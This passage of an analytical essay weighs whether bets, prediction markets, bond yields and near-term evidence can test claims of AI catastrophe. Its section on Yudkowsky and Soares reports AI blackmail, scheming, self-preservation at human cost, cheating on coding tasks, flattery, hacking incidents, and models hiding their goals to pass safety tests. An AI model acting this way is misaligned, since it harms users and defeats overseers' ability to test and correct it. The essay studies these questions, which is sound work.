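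The side each bettor took does not show how dangerous they think AI is. Christiano lost to Yudkowsky, but he was already a proponent of AI risk claims. Barnett now expects AI to transform the economy decades earlier than he once did, but in a later essay he criticized stories of AI doom as unfalsifiable. Marcus and Brundage disagree about how soon AI will match the best humans, but Marcus worries that AI will advance faster than alignment work, and Brundage thinks society should create ways to slow AI development. An economic boom by 2033 would not settle much about the danger either, because participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about whether such rapid growth should make people more or less worried.

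Bets on the speed of AI progress matter to skeptics who doubt that AI will soon be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Each milestone reached early weakens their case. But someone who expects very capable AI and thinks people will keep it under control could have taken the winning side of both settled bets.

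## Bets and market prices on the catastrophe itself

Bets on the speed of AI progress don't settle whether AI is dangerous, so some people have tried betting on the catastrophe itself. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a similar wager before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. They could bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world, though nobody could have collected on a bet that the entire world would be destroyed.

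### Why a "yes" on extinction never pays

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity before 2030 trades at 7 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% has no financial reason to buy it, because she would not be alive to collect the dollar, and she would lose her 7 cents if humanity survived. The contract would be worth nothing to her even if she thought extinction was 99% likely. If the contract were on an event she would survive, with the same price and a 30% chance, she would expect to gain 23 cents by buying it.

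*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on LessWrong, derives a general rule for people who can only spend their winnings if humanity survives. The most they should pay for a $1 contract on any event is

break-even price = P(event, if humanity survives)

For extinction this is zero. According to the post, that is probably a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi have no markets on human extinction.

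The skeptic has the opposite advantage, since NO pays out in every future where he is alive to collect. This should push the price toward zero, but the long wait deters traders, as in other long-range markets. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a copy of one user's Manifold listings, includes a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, priced at 14% with 814 traders. Buying NO at 86 would earn 16% in total over more than 70 years, or about 0.2% a year. A proponent who pushes such a price up does so only to express an opinion, so a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls many of these markets "mana-weighted polls", mana being Manifold's play money.

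Forecasters who don't trade have given much lower probabilities. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) stood at 2%, based on forecasts from 76 people. This evidence is also flawed, because a proponent of the risk claim can only lose points by giving a high probability. Her score falls if humanity survives, and nobody will look at it if humanity doesn't.

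Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid the problem with a Manifold market on extinction by 2030 that resolves as void in 2027. Traders get their stakes back when it resolves, but someone who buys YES at 12% can sell at 20% before then and use the profit. The market is therefore a bet on how worried other traders will become. Like intersubjective scoring, it rewards people for predicting opinions that may be wrong.

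An older Manifold listing has the voided market at 12% and an ordinary market on extinction before 2030 at 7%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, another LessWrong post, found them at 13% and 5%. The gap may exist because the voided market doesn't pay out for YES. But Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his views, so the higher price isn't necessarily more accurate.

The same post found prices of 12% to 13% on extinction before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150, and took this to mean that traders see little risk between 2060 and 2150. That may be right, but we would also expect such similar prices if nobody had much reason to trade in any of the four markets.

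### Paying the pessimist first

In a prepaid bet, the skeptic pays the proponent up front, while the money is still useful, and the proponent repays it with a premium if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known one with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030. The terms favor Caplan in some futures that proponents would call catastrophic. He wins if any biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth, even if AI rules them. He also wins if a person in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, although he might have trouble collecting. (The terms provide for his heirs.)

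In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced that he had paid Greg Colbourn, an advocate of pausing AI, $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. Colbourn had already made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had lost confidence in spending on existential risk. Grilo explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) that he gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. Colbourn will owe €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

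To see what probability of doom these terms imply, let r be the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, T the number of years and d the chance of doom. A dollar today is worth (1 + r)^T dollars at the end of the bet. The proponent must then repay two dollars, but only if the world survives, so she expects to repay 2(1 − d). She breaks even when

(1 + r)^T = 2(1 − d), which gives d = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

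If her own estimate is higher than this, she should expect to gain. The skeptic should expect to gain if his estimate is lower.

| Bet | Wait | Real return if repaid | Break-even chance of doom at r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 years | 21% a year | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Just under 4 years | About 20% a year | 46% |

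The implied probability of catastrophe depends on the interest rate, especially over long periods. For the 2017 bet, it falls to 17% at a rate of 4% and to zero at 5.5%, because Caplan could then have doubled his money without betting. He wrote that he saw the bet mainly as a wager that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

### Other reasons to take the bet

The bet does not show that Yudkowsky gave doom at least a 35% chance. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. As a joke, he decided to exploit Caplan's streak by getting him to bet on the world's survival. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", though he thought readers might still learn something from the fact that survival until 2030 was the most he had felt he could reasonably ask for.

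The sums are also tiny. One reader of Caplan's announcement objected that a bet is weak evidence of sincerity if the stakes are trivial compared with what the bettors will earn over the same period. Yudkowsky could lose about $100 in today's money over 13 years, and many people would pay that for the publicity.

Another reader described a bet that would be more revealing. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit only if he puts the chance of that outcome below 1%. The bet is much closer to Yudkowsky's actual claim than one on extinction by a particular date, but it is also small and raises the same doubts about motive.

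Whoever pays first also has to trust the other person. If c is the chance that a surviving proponent actually repays, the break-even formula becomes

d = 1 − (1 + r)^T / (2c)

At a 2% interest rate, Caplan, who dismisses the idea of AI-driven extinction, needed at least a 65% chance of repayment to come out ahead on the 2017 bet. He therefore breaks even at a 35% chance of doom if he is certain to be repaid should the world survive, and at 19% if that repayment is only 80% likely. Grilo did a similar calculation with a 5% return and found that he needed 60% of the money back, while he expected 90%.

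A proponent who expects the catastrophe has little reason to keep money for repaying the debt, so lending to her is risky. Commenters on Grilo's post suggested holding the repayment in escrow or securing it against a house. Escrow would protect the skeptic but remove most of the benefit to the proponent. If Colbourn received €10,000 and had to lock up €20,000 until 2028, he would have less money to use before the catastrophe than if he had never bet. Smart contracts, which enforce payment by computer code, would tie up even more, because the collateral must still cover the repayment if its value falls. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a contract secured on his house probably couldn't be enforced.

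Colbourn said his major motivation for accepting was signaling. He also thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028, and he expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double over the period if humanity survived. With that return, the formula gives a break-even chance of doom below zero, so he could have liked the terms even if he thought AI posed no risk. He did say he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would not have to repay because of doom, but readers know this from his statement, and the bet adds little beyond evidence that he was serious.

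The value of money can also change, as with the MacAskill–Moll growth bet. If AI makes survivors so rich that a dollar in 2030 matters only a third as much to them as a dollar today, Caplan's 2026 terms are attractive even to a borrower who thinks there is no chance of doom.

### The challenge to borrow or sell short

When Caplan announced the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 3% above inflation, that would have been cheaper than paying Caplan 5.5%. Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of doom wouldn't affect the comparison, because doom would cancel both debts.

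In 2026, Caplan wrote that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and that people who took the view seriously obviously would. The economist Tyler Cowen has similarly asked why worried people don't take on debt or short the market (bet that share prices will fall).

For most proponents, though, ordinary interest rates are reason enough not to borrow. Suppose a proponent can borrow at 10% and would otherwise earn 4% on her savings. Borrowing to spend sooner is worth it only if she puts her chance of surviving each year below 1.04/1.10, or 94.5%, which means a risk of doom above 5.5% a year, or about 43% over a decade. The median proponent in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with an estimate of 20% by 2100. Even if all of that risk fell within the next ten years, it would be only 2.2% a year.

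Cheaper credit makes the challenge harder to dismiss. At 6% interest the threshold is 1.9% a year, so a homeowner with a low mortgage rate and short timelines might have some reason to borrow more. But she would also have to consider how she would live if she were wrong. Even if she gives doom a 60% chance, she still has a 40% chance of having to repay the debt, and extra money becomes less useful the faster she spends it.

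The challenge is stronger against people who expect doom within a few years, such as Colbourn. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, argued that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing the €10,000 and repaying about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. Loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% a year, the rate could rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral. But he had offered to make prepaid bets of up to $250,000 and was willing to sell a rental house if he had to repay, which is fairly close to the behavior Caplan says he has never seen.

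Selling short has a worse timing problem. A short seller profits only if prices fall while there is still time to collect the money and spend it, and a sudden catastrophe would leave no time. If AI becomes very capable first, as most proponents expect, shares in the companies that make it could rise enough to bankrupt the short seller before anything goes wrong. Someone with those beliefs might do better to buy the shares.

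Both versions of the challenge also assume that a worried person mainly wants to enjoy her last years, but Colbourn wanted to prevent the catastrophe. Others care about family or about causes that only matter if people survive, so it makes sense for them to plan for futures where their money can still do some good. Many people feared nuclear war in the 1960s without running up debts, and few would call them insincere.

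The break-even rule from the LessWrong post suggests a better bet for such people. If an event makes survival more likely, a contract on it is worth more than its plain probability to someone who can only spend money if she survives:

break-even price = P(event) × P(survival if the event happens) / P(survival)

Suppose a proponent gives humanity a 70% chance of surviving until 2030, but 90% if governments pass a strict AI law, and gives such a law a 20% chance. She should pay up to 26 cents, rather than 20, for a contract that pays $1 if the law passes. The gap is much smaller over short periods. In the post's example, doom within the year has a 3% chance, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would nearly rule it out by delaying AI. A 9-cent contract on the invasion is then worth 9.27 cents. Proponents would also have to be right about which events are evidence of safety. Governments might pass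 an emergency AI law because things were going badly.

### Interest rates as a test

If many people acted as Caplan suggests, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, January 2023) bases an argument about AI on this effect. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the view that market prices already reflect what is known.) Unlike an extinction market, the bond market involves enormous sums, and investors can profit from a change in expectations long before the event.

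Their reasoning uses a standard model of saving. People lend money only if the interest makes up for spending it later instead of now. If g is the yearly growth of their spending, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and ρ is their ordinary impatience, the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate would rise to 11%, because people who will soon be rich have little reason to save. If they instead expected growth to stay at 2% but saw a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 8%, because they might not live to spend their savings. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) applies the same logic to US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

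Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the theory for both growth and extinction. Expecting either outcome would raise rates, so one couldn't tell from a high rate alone which outcome investors expected.

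Low rates are also better evidence against confident forecasts than against moderate ones. Let p be the chance that, before a bond is repaid, AI will either kill everyone or make them so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them. Investors would then value the bond at only 1 − p of its usual price, which adds about ln(1/(1 − p))/T to its yearly yield:

| Chance of doom or extreme abundance before repayment | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
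|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5.4 points |

If investors expected either outcome with 80% probability within ten years, the effect on interest rates would be hard to miss. But a 20% chance over 30 years would add less than a percentage point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. Most proponents' estimates are much closer to 20% than to 80%.

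A January 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, also questions the model, objecting that growth "is not really one thing". People would have less reason to save if AI mostly gave them more of what they already buy. But if it brought treatments that no amount of money can buy now, they might want to save more, and rates could fall. It is also not obvious that many people respond to fear of extinction by spending their savings.

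Interest rates could also rise because people compete to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives, a motive that has little to do with either doom or abundance. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world where AI takes over workers' jobs and the income goes to whoever controls the AI, with richer households getting a larger share. In the main version of the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

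### Where rates stood in 2026

Nothing like that had happened by late 2026, but long-term rates were no longer low. In August, Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the real yield on 30-year US government bonds at around 3%, close to an 18-year high. By October the nominal 10-year yield had reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in 10-year yields since late February was in real yields, which are adjusted for inflation.

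AI is one suspected cause of the higher interest rates, mainly because it costs so much to build. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Governments were also borrowing heavily, with a US deficit of about 6% of the economy. When so many borrowers need money, lenders can demand higher rates whatever they think AI will do to the world.

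Strategists at the bank ING tried to separate these causes. They attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity gains, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Expected growth from AI would therefore explain around 14% of the rise. If long-term yields had risen by a full percentage point, that would be 0.14 points, which corresponds in the table to about a 4% chance of doom or extreme abundance within 30 years. Even 4% is probably too high a reading of the yields, since ordinary productivity gains could explain all 0.14 points. The 10-year real yield was also about 2.9%, below the 4% it reached during the dot-com boom, which led to neither doom nor extreme abundance.

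The economist Robin Brooks doubts that AI matters even that much. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), he argued that US data on saving and investment pointed overwhelmingly to the government deficit as the cause of higher yields. AI shares fell in November after the midterm elections because investors feared tighter rules on data centers, and Brooks treated this as a natural experiment. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he found that two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the rate implied for ten-year borrowing starting ten years later did not. He reasoned that this rate should also have fallen if AI had been holding up long-term rates.

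One week is limited evidence, and another episode suggests the opposite. On October 15, the 30-year yield fell by a tenth of a percentage point to 5.43%, although two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, links the fall to worries about AI and growth. In the model, fear of extinction raises yields, so investors that day seem to have been worried about the economy.

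Real yields are near an 18-year high, so anyone who read the 2023 argument, decided that markets were wrong about AI and bet against long-term US government bonds has probably seen those bonds fall in price. But an investor worried only about the deficit could have made the same trade.

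## Can near-term results test a claim about catastrophe?

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu lost their bet on the speed of AI progress without coming to believe that AI would cause a catastrophe. In November 2025, they and Ege Erdil argued that the best-known case for catastrophe could never lose a bet this way, because it makes no predictions that anyone could check beforehand. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. (The three founded Mechanize, and they mention that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world, so they are not neutral.)

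### The charge

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very unlike ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants and produced people who love ice cream. That taste would have been hard to predict, and they think it will be just as hard to predict what a mature AI will want.

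Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. But they think a theory about what training does to AI systems should also apply to systems we already have. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligent AI "functionally unfalsifiable". Later events could still show that such a theory is wrong, but too late for anyone to use the result.

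Yudkowsky and Soares do list six kinds of evidence in an online appendix:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- An earlier Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
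- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect blackmail, cheating, flattery and hatred from AIs if they have alien drives, but not if they are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do these things too, so the behavior fits a theory of human-like drives better. They add that such behavior is rare. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

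Both sides have a point, because they are arguing against different rival hypotheses. Suppose a list like this had an 80% chance of appearing if AIs have alien drives, 70% if they have human-like drives, and 10% if they are easy to make nice. The list would favor alien drives over AIs being easy to make nice by eight to one (3 bits), but over human-like drives by only eight to seven (0.2 bits). A commenter on the essay also doubted that the difference between alien and human-like drives matters much, since selfishness alone might make a person who became superintelligent dangerous.

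Some people who predict an AI catastrophe defend their view by saying that a prediction can only be tested against a rival one. They expected general AI that acts like an agent when many people thought it was impossible or would only ever be a tool, and they could have been wrong about that. But a skeptic who also expects such AI and thinks it will turn out fine makes the same near-term predictions, so near-term results can't test either view against the other.

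This is a fair reply to anyone who says that proponents have never risked being wrong. It doesn't fully answer Barnett and colleagues, who complain that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for any result. These critics say the two didn't predict today's language models or how easy it would be to make AI this capable friendly, yet maintained each time that their theory had always been compatible with what happened.

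A claim may be true even if nobody can check it in advance. But if it implies nothing about the near term, near-term news can't count for or against it. A proponent who became more confident because of ChatGPT must therefore accept that some other outcome would have made them less confident. If no outcome would have done so, all of their confidence has to come from the theoretical argument.

### Predicting the end without the path

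Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays the best chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Similarly, nobody can say in which second a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. So someone who failed to predict what AI would look like in 2025 isn't necessarily wrong about where AI will end up.

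In both examples, though, the confidence comes from earlier tests. The program has beaten people many times, and physicists have measured the half-life using other atoms. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather two months ahead, but their forecasts for 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070 that people can check sooner. The chess comparison also assumes that AI will act as a single opponent, that it will want to win, and that people must lose if it wins. Nobody has observed a civilization take any of the paths Yudkowsky has in mind, so he needs some other reason to think that nearly all of them lead to the same end.

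Bets on a long list of predictions could score the claim that the path is unpredictable. In the debates that led to the olympiad bet, Yudkowsky proposed that Paul Christiano list many predictions of smooth progress. Yudkowsky could then bet against the whole list without making detailed predictions himself. If Christiano gave each prediction a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 75%, 30 or 40 independent results would usually be enough to favor one of them by twenty to one. They never got far with the idea, and it would have tested whether progress is smooth, which bears on the danger only indirectly.

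### What weak systems can show

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that today's AI is a poor guide to what superintelligent AI will do. They say engineers can test their ideas only before AI is able to kill everyone, while a failure is survivable, but those ideas have to work on the first try once AI has that ability. They consider good behavior now weak evidence because companies trained the models repeatedly until they behaved that way, and because many different goals could lead an AI to act nice in some situations.

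Barnett and colleagues respond that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, and the cookies alone don't settle which. We still eat them because the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence. But that judgment relies on what we already know about coworkers, who hardly ever poison people. The comparison doesn't help much with AI, because how often training produces dangerous goals is what is in dispute.

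Others defend the argument for catastrophe by saying that it follows from how capable AI would work and so doesn't need early data. One commenter on the essay gave the example of an AI that behaves well during training so that nobody will change its goals. A person can think of this strategy, but a weak model may not be able to, so we shouldn't expect weak models to use it. The commenter also complained that when researchers get a model to behave in a worrying way, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, although its purpose was only to show that the behavior is possible.

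A structural argument can be sound without early data, but people can study some of its premises now. One such premise is that training shapes an AI's motives as loosely as evolution shaped ours. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could select only through genes, which hold none of what a person learns in life, while training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. Children raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest reliably come to think so too. Their objection is also a structural argument, and experiments on how well trained behavior carries over to new situations would be evidence about both arguments.

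### Whether failures would come by degrees

Barnett and colleagues mainly reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, able to resist control in only some circumstances. People would see problems during that stage and fix them. They say this process made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any grand solution to alignment.

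In an appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection with a story about enslaving young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody knows this about dragons, because dragons don't exist. But the story raises the serious possibility that behavior can change suddenly even if ability grows smoothly. An AI that cooperates only because it would lose a fight has no reason to misbehave until it expects to win.

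For that to happen without warning, every earlier system has to judge its chances correctly. If n systems would turn on people once they thought they could win, and each has an independent chance m of trying too early, then

P(no warning) = (1 − m)ⁿ

If 50 such systems each have a 5% chance of giving a warning, the chance of no warning is only 8%, but it rises to 78% if each has a 0.5% chance. Systems built in similar ways might also make the same judgment, in which case 50 of them would give little more warning than one. The counter-reply is therefore stronger the more reckless and varied the early systems are.

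The break-ins of 2026 look more like recklessness than patience. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and an AI waiting for a better opportunity would be unlikely to draw attention to itself by hacking a well-known company. This supports the expectation that failures will be visible, but it gives no reassurance about what the same recklessness would do in a stronger system.

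How long the middle stage lasts also matters. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts two views. If AI speeds up AI research slightly at first, then modestly, then dramatically, and companies release each improvement before the next arrives, people will have years to notice problems. If AI takes over most of the research inside a company, years of progress could fit into months, and outsiders might see little of it. AI could then still improve in steps, but too quickly for anyone to learn much from each step.

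### What a proxy is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on the gap between a near-term result and the catastrophe:

odds after = odds before × P(result if a catastrophe is coming) / P(result if it isn't)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm gives the evidence in bits. A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Moving to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, takes a likelihood ratio of 99/4, or about 25, which is 4.6 bits.

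Now suppose a near-term proxy has a 60% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and 50% if it isn't:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Evidence for catastrophe | The skeptic's 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60/50 = 1.2 | 0.26 bits | 1.2% |
| No | 40/50 = 0.8 | −0.32 bits | 0.8% |

To reach 20%, the skeptic would need 18 independent proxies like this to come out Yes and none to come out No. Even if a catastrophe is coming, four in ten will come out No, so each proxy adds only 0.029 bits on average, and reaching 20% takes about 160 of them. It is therefore unsurprising that the best question in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was worth only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement.

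Proxies are often weak because they test one step of a long argument. Take an experiment on whether AI systems develop goals that nobody intended. Say it comes out positive 90% of the time if they do and 10% if they don't, which makes a positive result worth 3.2 bits on that narrow question. But a catastrophe also requires that the goals are dangerous, that the AI is capable enough and that people fail to stop it. Suppose AIs have unintended goals in 95% of the futures with a catastrophe and in 60% of those without one. Then

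P(positive if catastrophe) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

P(positive if none) = 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.58

The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.5, and the evidence falls from 3.2 bits to 0.57 bits. A better experiment would barely help, because even a perfect one could give a ratio of only 95/60 (about 1.58), or 0.66 bits.

A negative result would be much stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.14/0.42, or one third, which is 1.6 bits against a catastrophe. If the argument for catastrophe needs every one of its steps, confirming a step that many skeptics also accept supports it only slightly, but refuting that step seriously weakens it. People who want to test the claim should therefore look for predictions that must be true if it is right and could soon turn out false.

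Safety tests with a low bar are lopsided in the other direction, with a failure giving much stronger evidence than a pass. Almost any AI that is safe to release should get through a test without breaking into another company's computers. If a safe system passes such a test 99.5% of the time and a dangerous one 95%, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 10 and provides 3.3 bits of evidence that the system is dangerous. A pass provides only 0.07 bits of evidence that it is safe. A proponent who reacted strongly to the Hugging Face attack, and hardly at all to the many ordinary days before it, could therefore be reasoning correctly.

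Small amounts of reassurance should still add up, and 50 independent passes would cancel one failure, but the passes may not be independent. If half of all dangerous systems would hide their goals and pass every test, even a million passes can at most halve the odds of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares can discount so many friendly conversations because they think nearly all dangerous systems would seem friendly at this stage, which would make friendliness almost no evidence of safety. Barnett and colleagues think at least some would already have revealed that they were dangerous.

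### Whether the probabilities mean anything

All of this arithmetic starts from a figure such as 1% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound way to arrive at one. They know of three methods:

- Induction uses past cases, the way insurers use past car accidents. AI-caused extinction has no past cases, and those people offer as substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, reveal nothing about whether we would lose control of a superintelligent AI.
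- Deduction uses a reliable model. Nobody alive has seen an asteroid cause a mass extinction, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture. There is no such model for AI.
- Subjective estimates rest on judgment. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th gave chances of extinction that differed by at least a factor of 100, after months of trying to persuade each other.

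Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can establish a good track record on rare disasters, which might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster's judgment. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million results with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

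Those figures are so large because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 results would be enough with either score. Of those, only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. A cruder mistake would take even fewer results to detect. If one forecaster gives every event a 1% chance and the other correctly gives each a one-in-a-million chance, the results of about 300 shared questions would favor the second by twenty to one.

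So we can in principle detect whether forecasters systematically exaggerate rare risks. But the practical objection still holds, because nobody has 300 independent questions about disasters that resemble losing control of AI, and a forecaster's record on earthquakes or coups might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules encourage high estimates, because they reward forecasters for reporting the average when torn between several figures. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. The average is 2.8%, far above three of the four. But if each figure really has a one in four chance of being right, the overall chance of the event is 2.8%, so reporting the average doesn't distort the estimate.

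Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related complaint that the estimates range from 0% to 99%. If cardiologists looked at the same scans and disagreed that much about a patient's risk of heart failure, we would doubt them. In the COVID pandemic, hospital case data went into models that people could check against deaths, but no such model connects a laboratory finding about deceptive AI to a 15% chance of extinction. Someone who says 30% can also claim to have been right whatever happens.

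The last point is true of every forecast between 0% and 100%, including a 30% chance of rain. We judge weather forecasters on many forecasts together. There won't be many extinction forecasts to judge this way, so the complaint is again about the missing track record.

Forecasters reply that a critic who calls the risk "negligible" is also estimating it, only more vaguely. They also say that numbers show how opinion shifts with the news. On Metaculus, the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion, while commentators were still contradicting each other. The invasion was also an unusual event, and the forecast was useful. But the question resolved within months, and forecasters could follow troop movements until then.

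A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. Their defense is mainly political, since they think that people who want a government to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers and that people who oppose restrictions don't. That may be a good principle for a democracy, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

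Another reader pointed out that any estimate depends on what people do about the risk. The chance that an asteroid kills us is lower if we would deflect it, but that lower chance is not a reason to leave it alone. For asteroids and climate change, scientists can at least estimate what would happen if nobody acted. With AI, that case is hard even to describe, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two forecasters who say 20% and 2% may therefore agree about the technology but disagree about how governments and companies will respond.

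The objection applies more strongly to starting estimates than to likelihood ratios. A proponent who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic who puts it at 1% may both have poor grounds for their numbers and still agree that some result should double the odds. The likelihood ratio is also a judgment, but it is often about something researchers can study, such as how often a safe model would fail a particular test.

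### Scoring the steps in between

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestone is meaningful. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure. But the question's criteria only required AI to do well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought this would be weak evidence even about whether AI could replace workers.

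RAND's researchers want to build a track record from such milestones. They propose regular tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Forecasters with the best records would then get more weight on longer-range questions. The researchers base their proposal on a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which identified people who consistently beat the baselines. The researchers also want standard wording, because different phrasings of the same question can move the median forecast by decades.

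This would fill a gap, since most forecasts about AI have come from one-off surveys or from people grading their own predictions. But the researchers admit that someone who is good at predicting exam scores may be bad at predicting when AI will match humans in general ability, and that nobody has worked out how to apply the weights to long-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The researchers also accept that most of their proposals would come too late if the shortest timelines are right.

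The choice of milestones matters more than the number of tournaments. Scores on another mathematics test could be used to see who understands AI progress, but proponents and many skeptics already expect that progress to be fast. RAND's researchers also recommend tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, including the share of experiments they run and of code they write. Those figures would be more useful for this dispute because they bear on whether there will be a long middle stage in which people can notice failures and fix them. AI companies have the best data, and they have commercial reasons not to share it.

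### Alarm that people can see coming

Near-term results also can't test a claim if people ignore what they already expect to see. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about this in 2023, after noticing that many people became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out. That makes sense only if the model surprised them, because if they had expected it, they should already have been that worried.

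He gives the example of someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the chance of doom at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her estimate today should be

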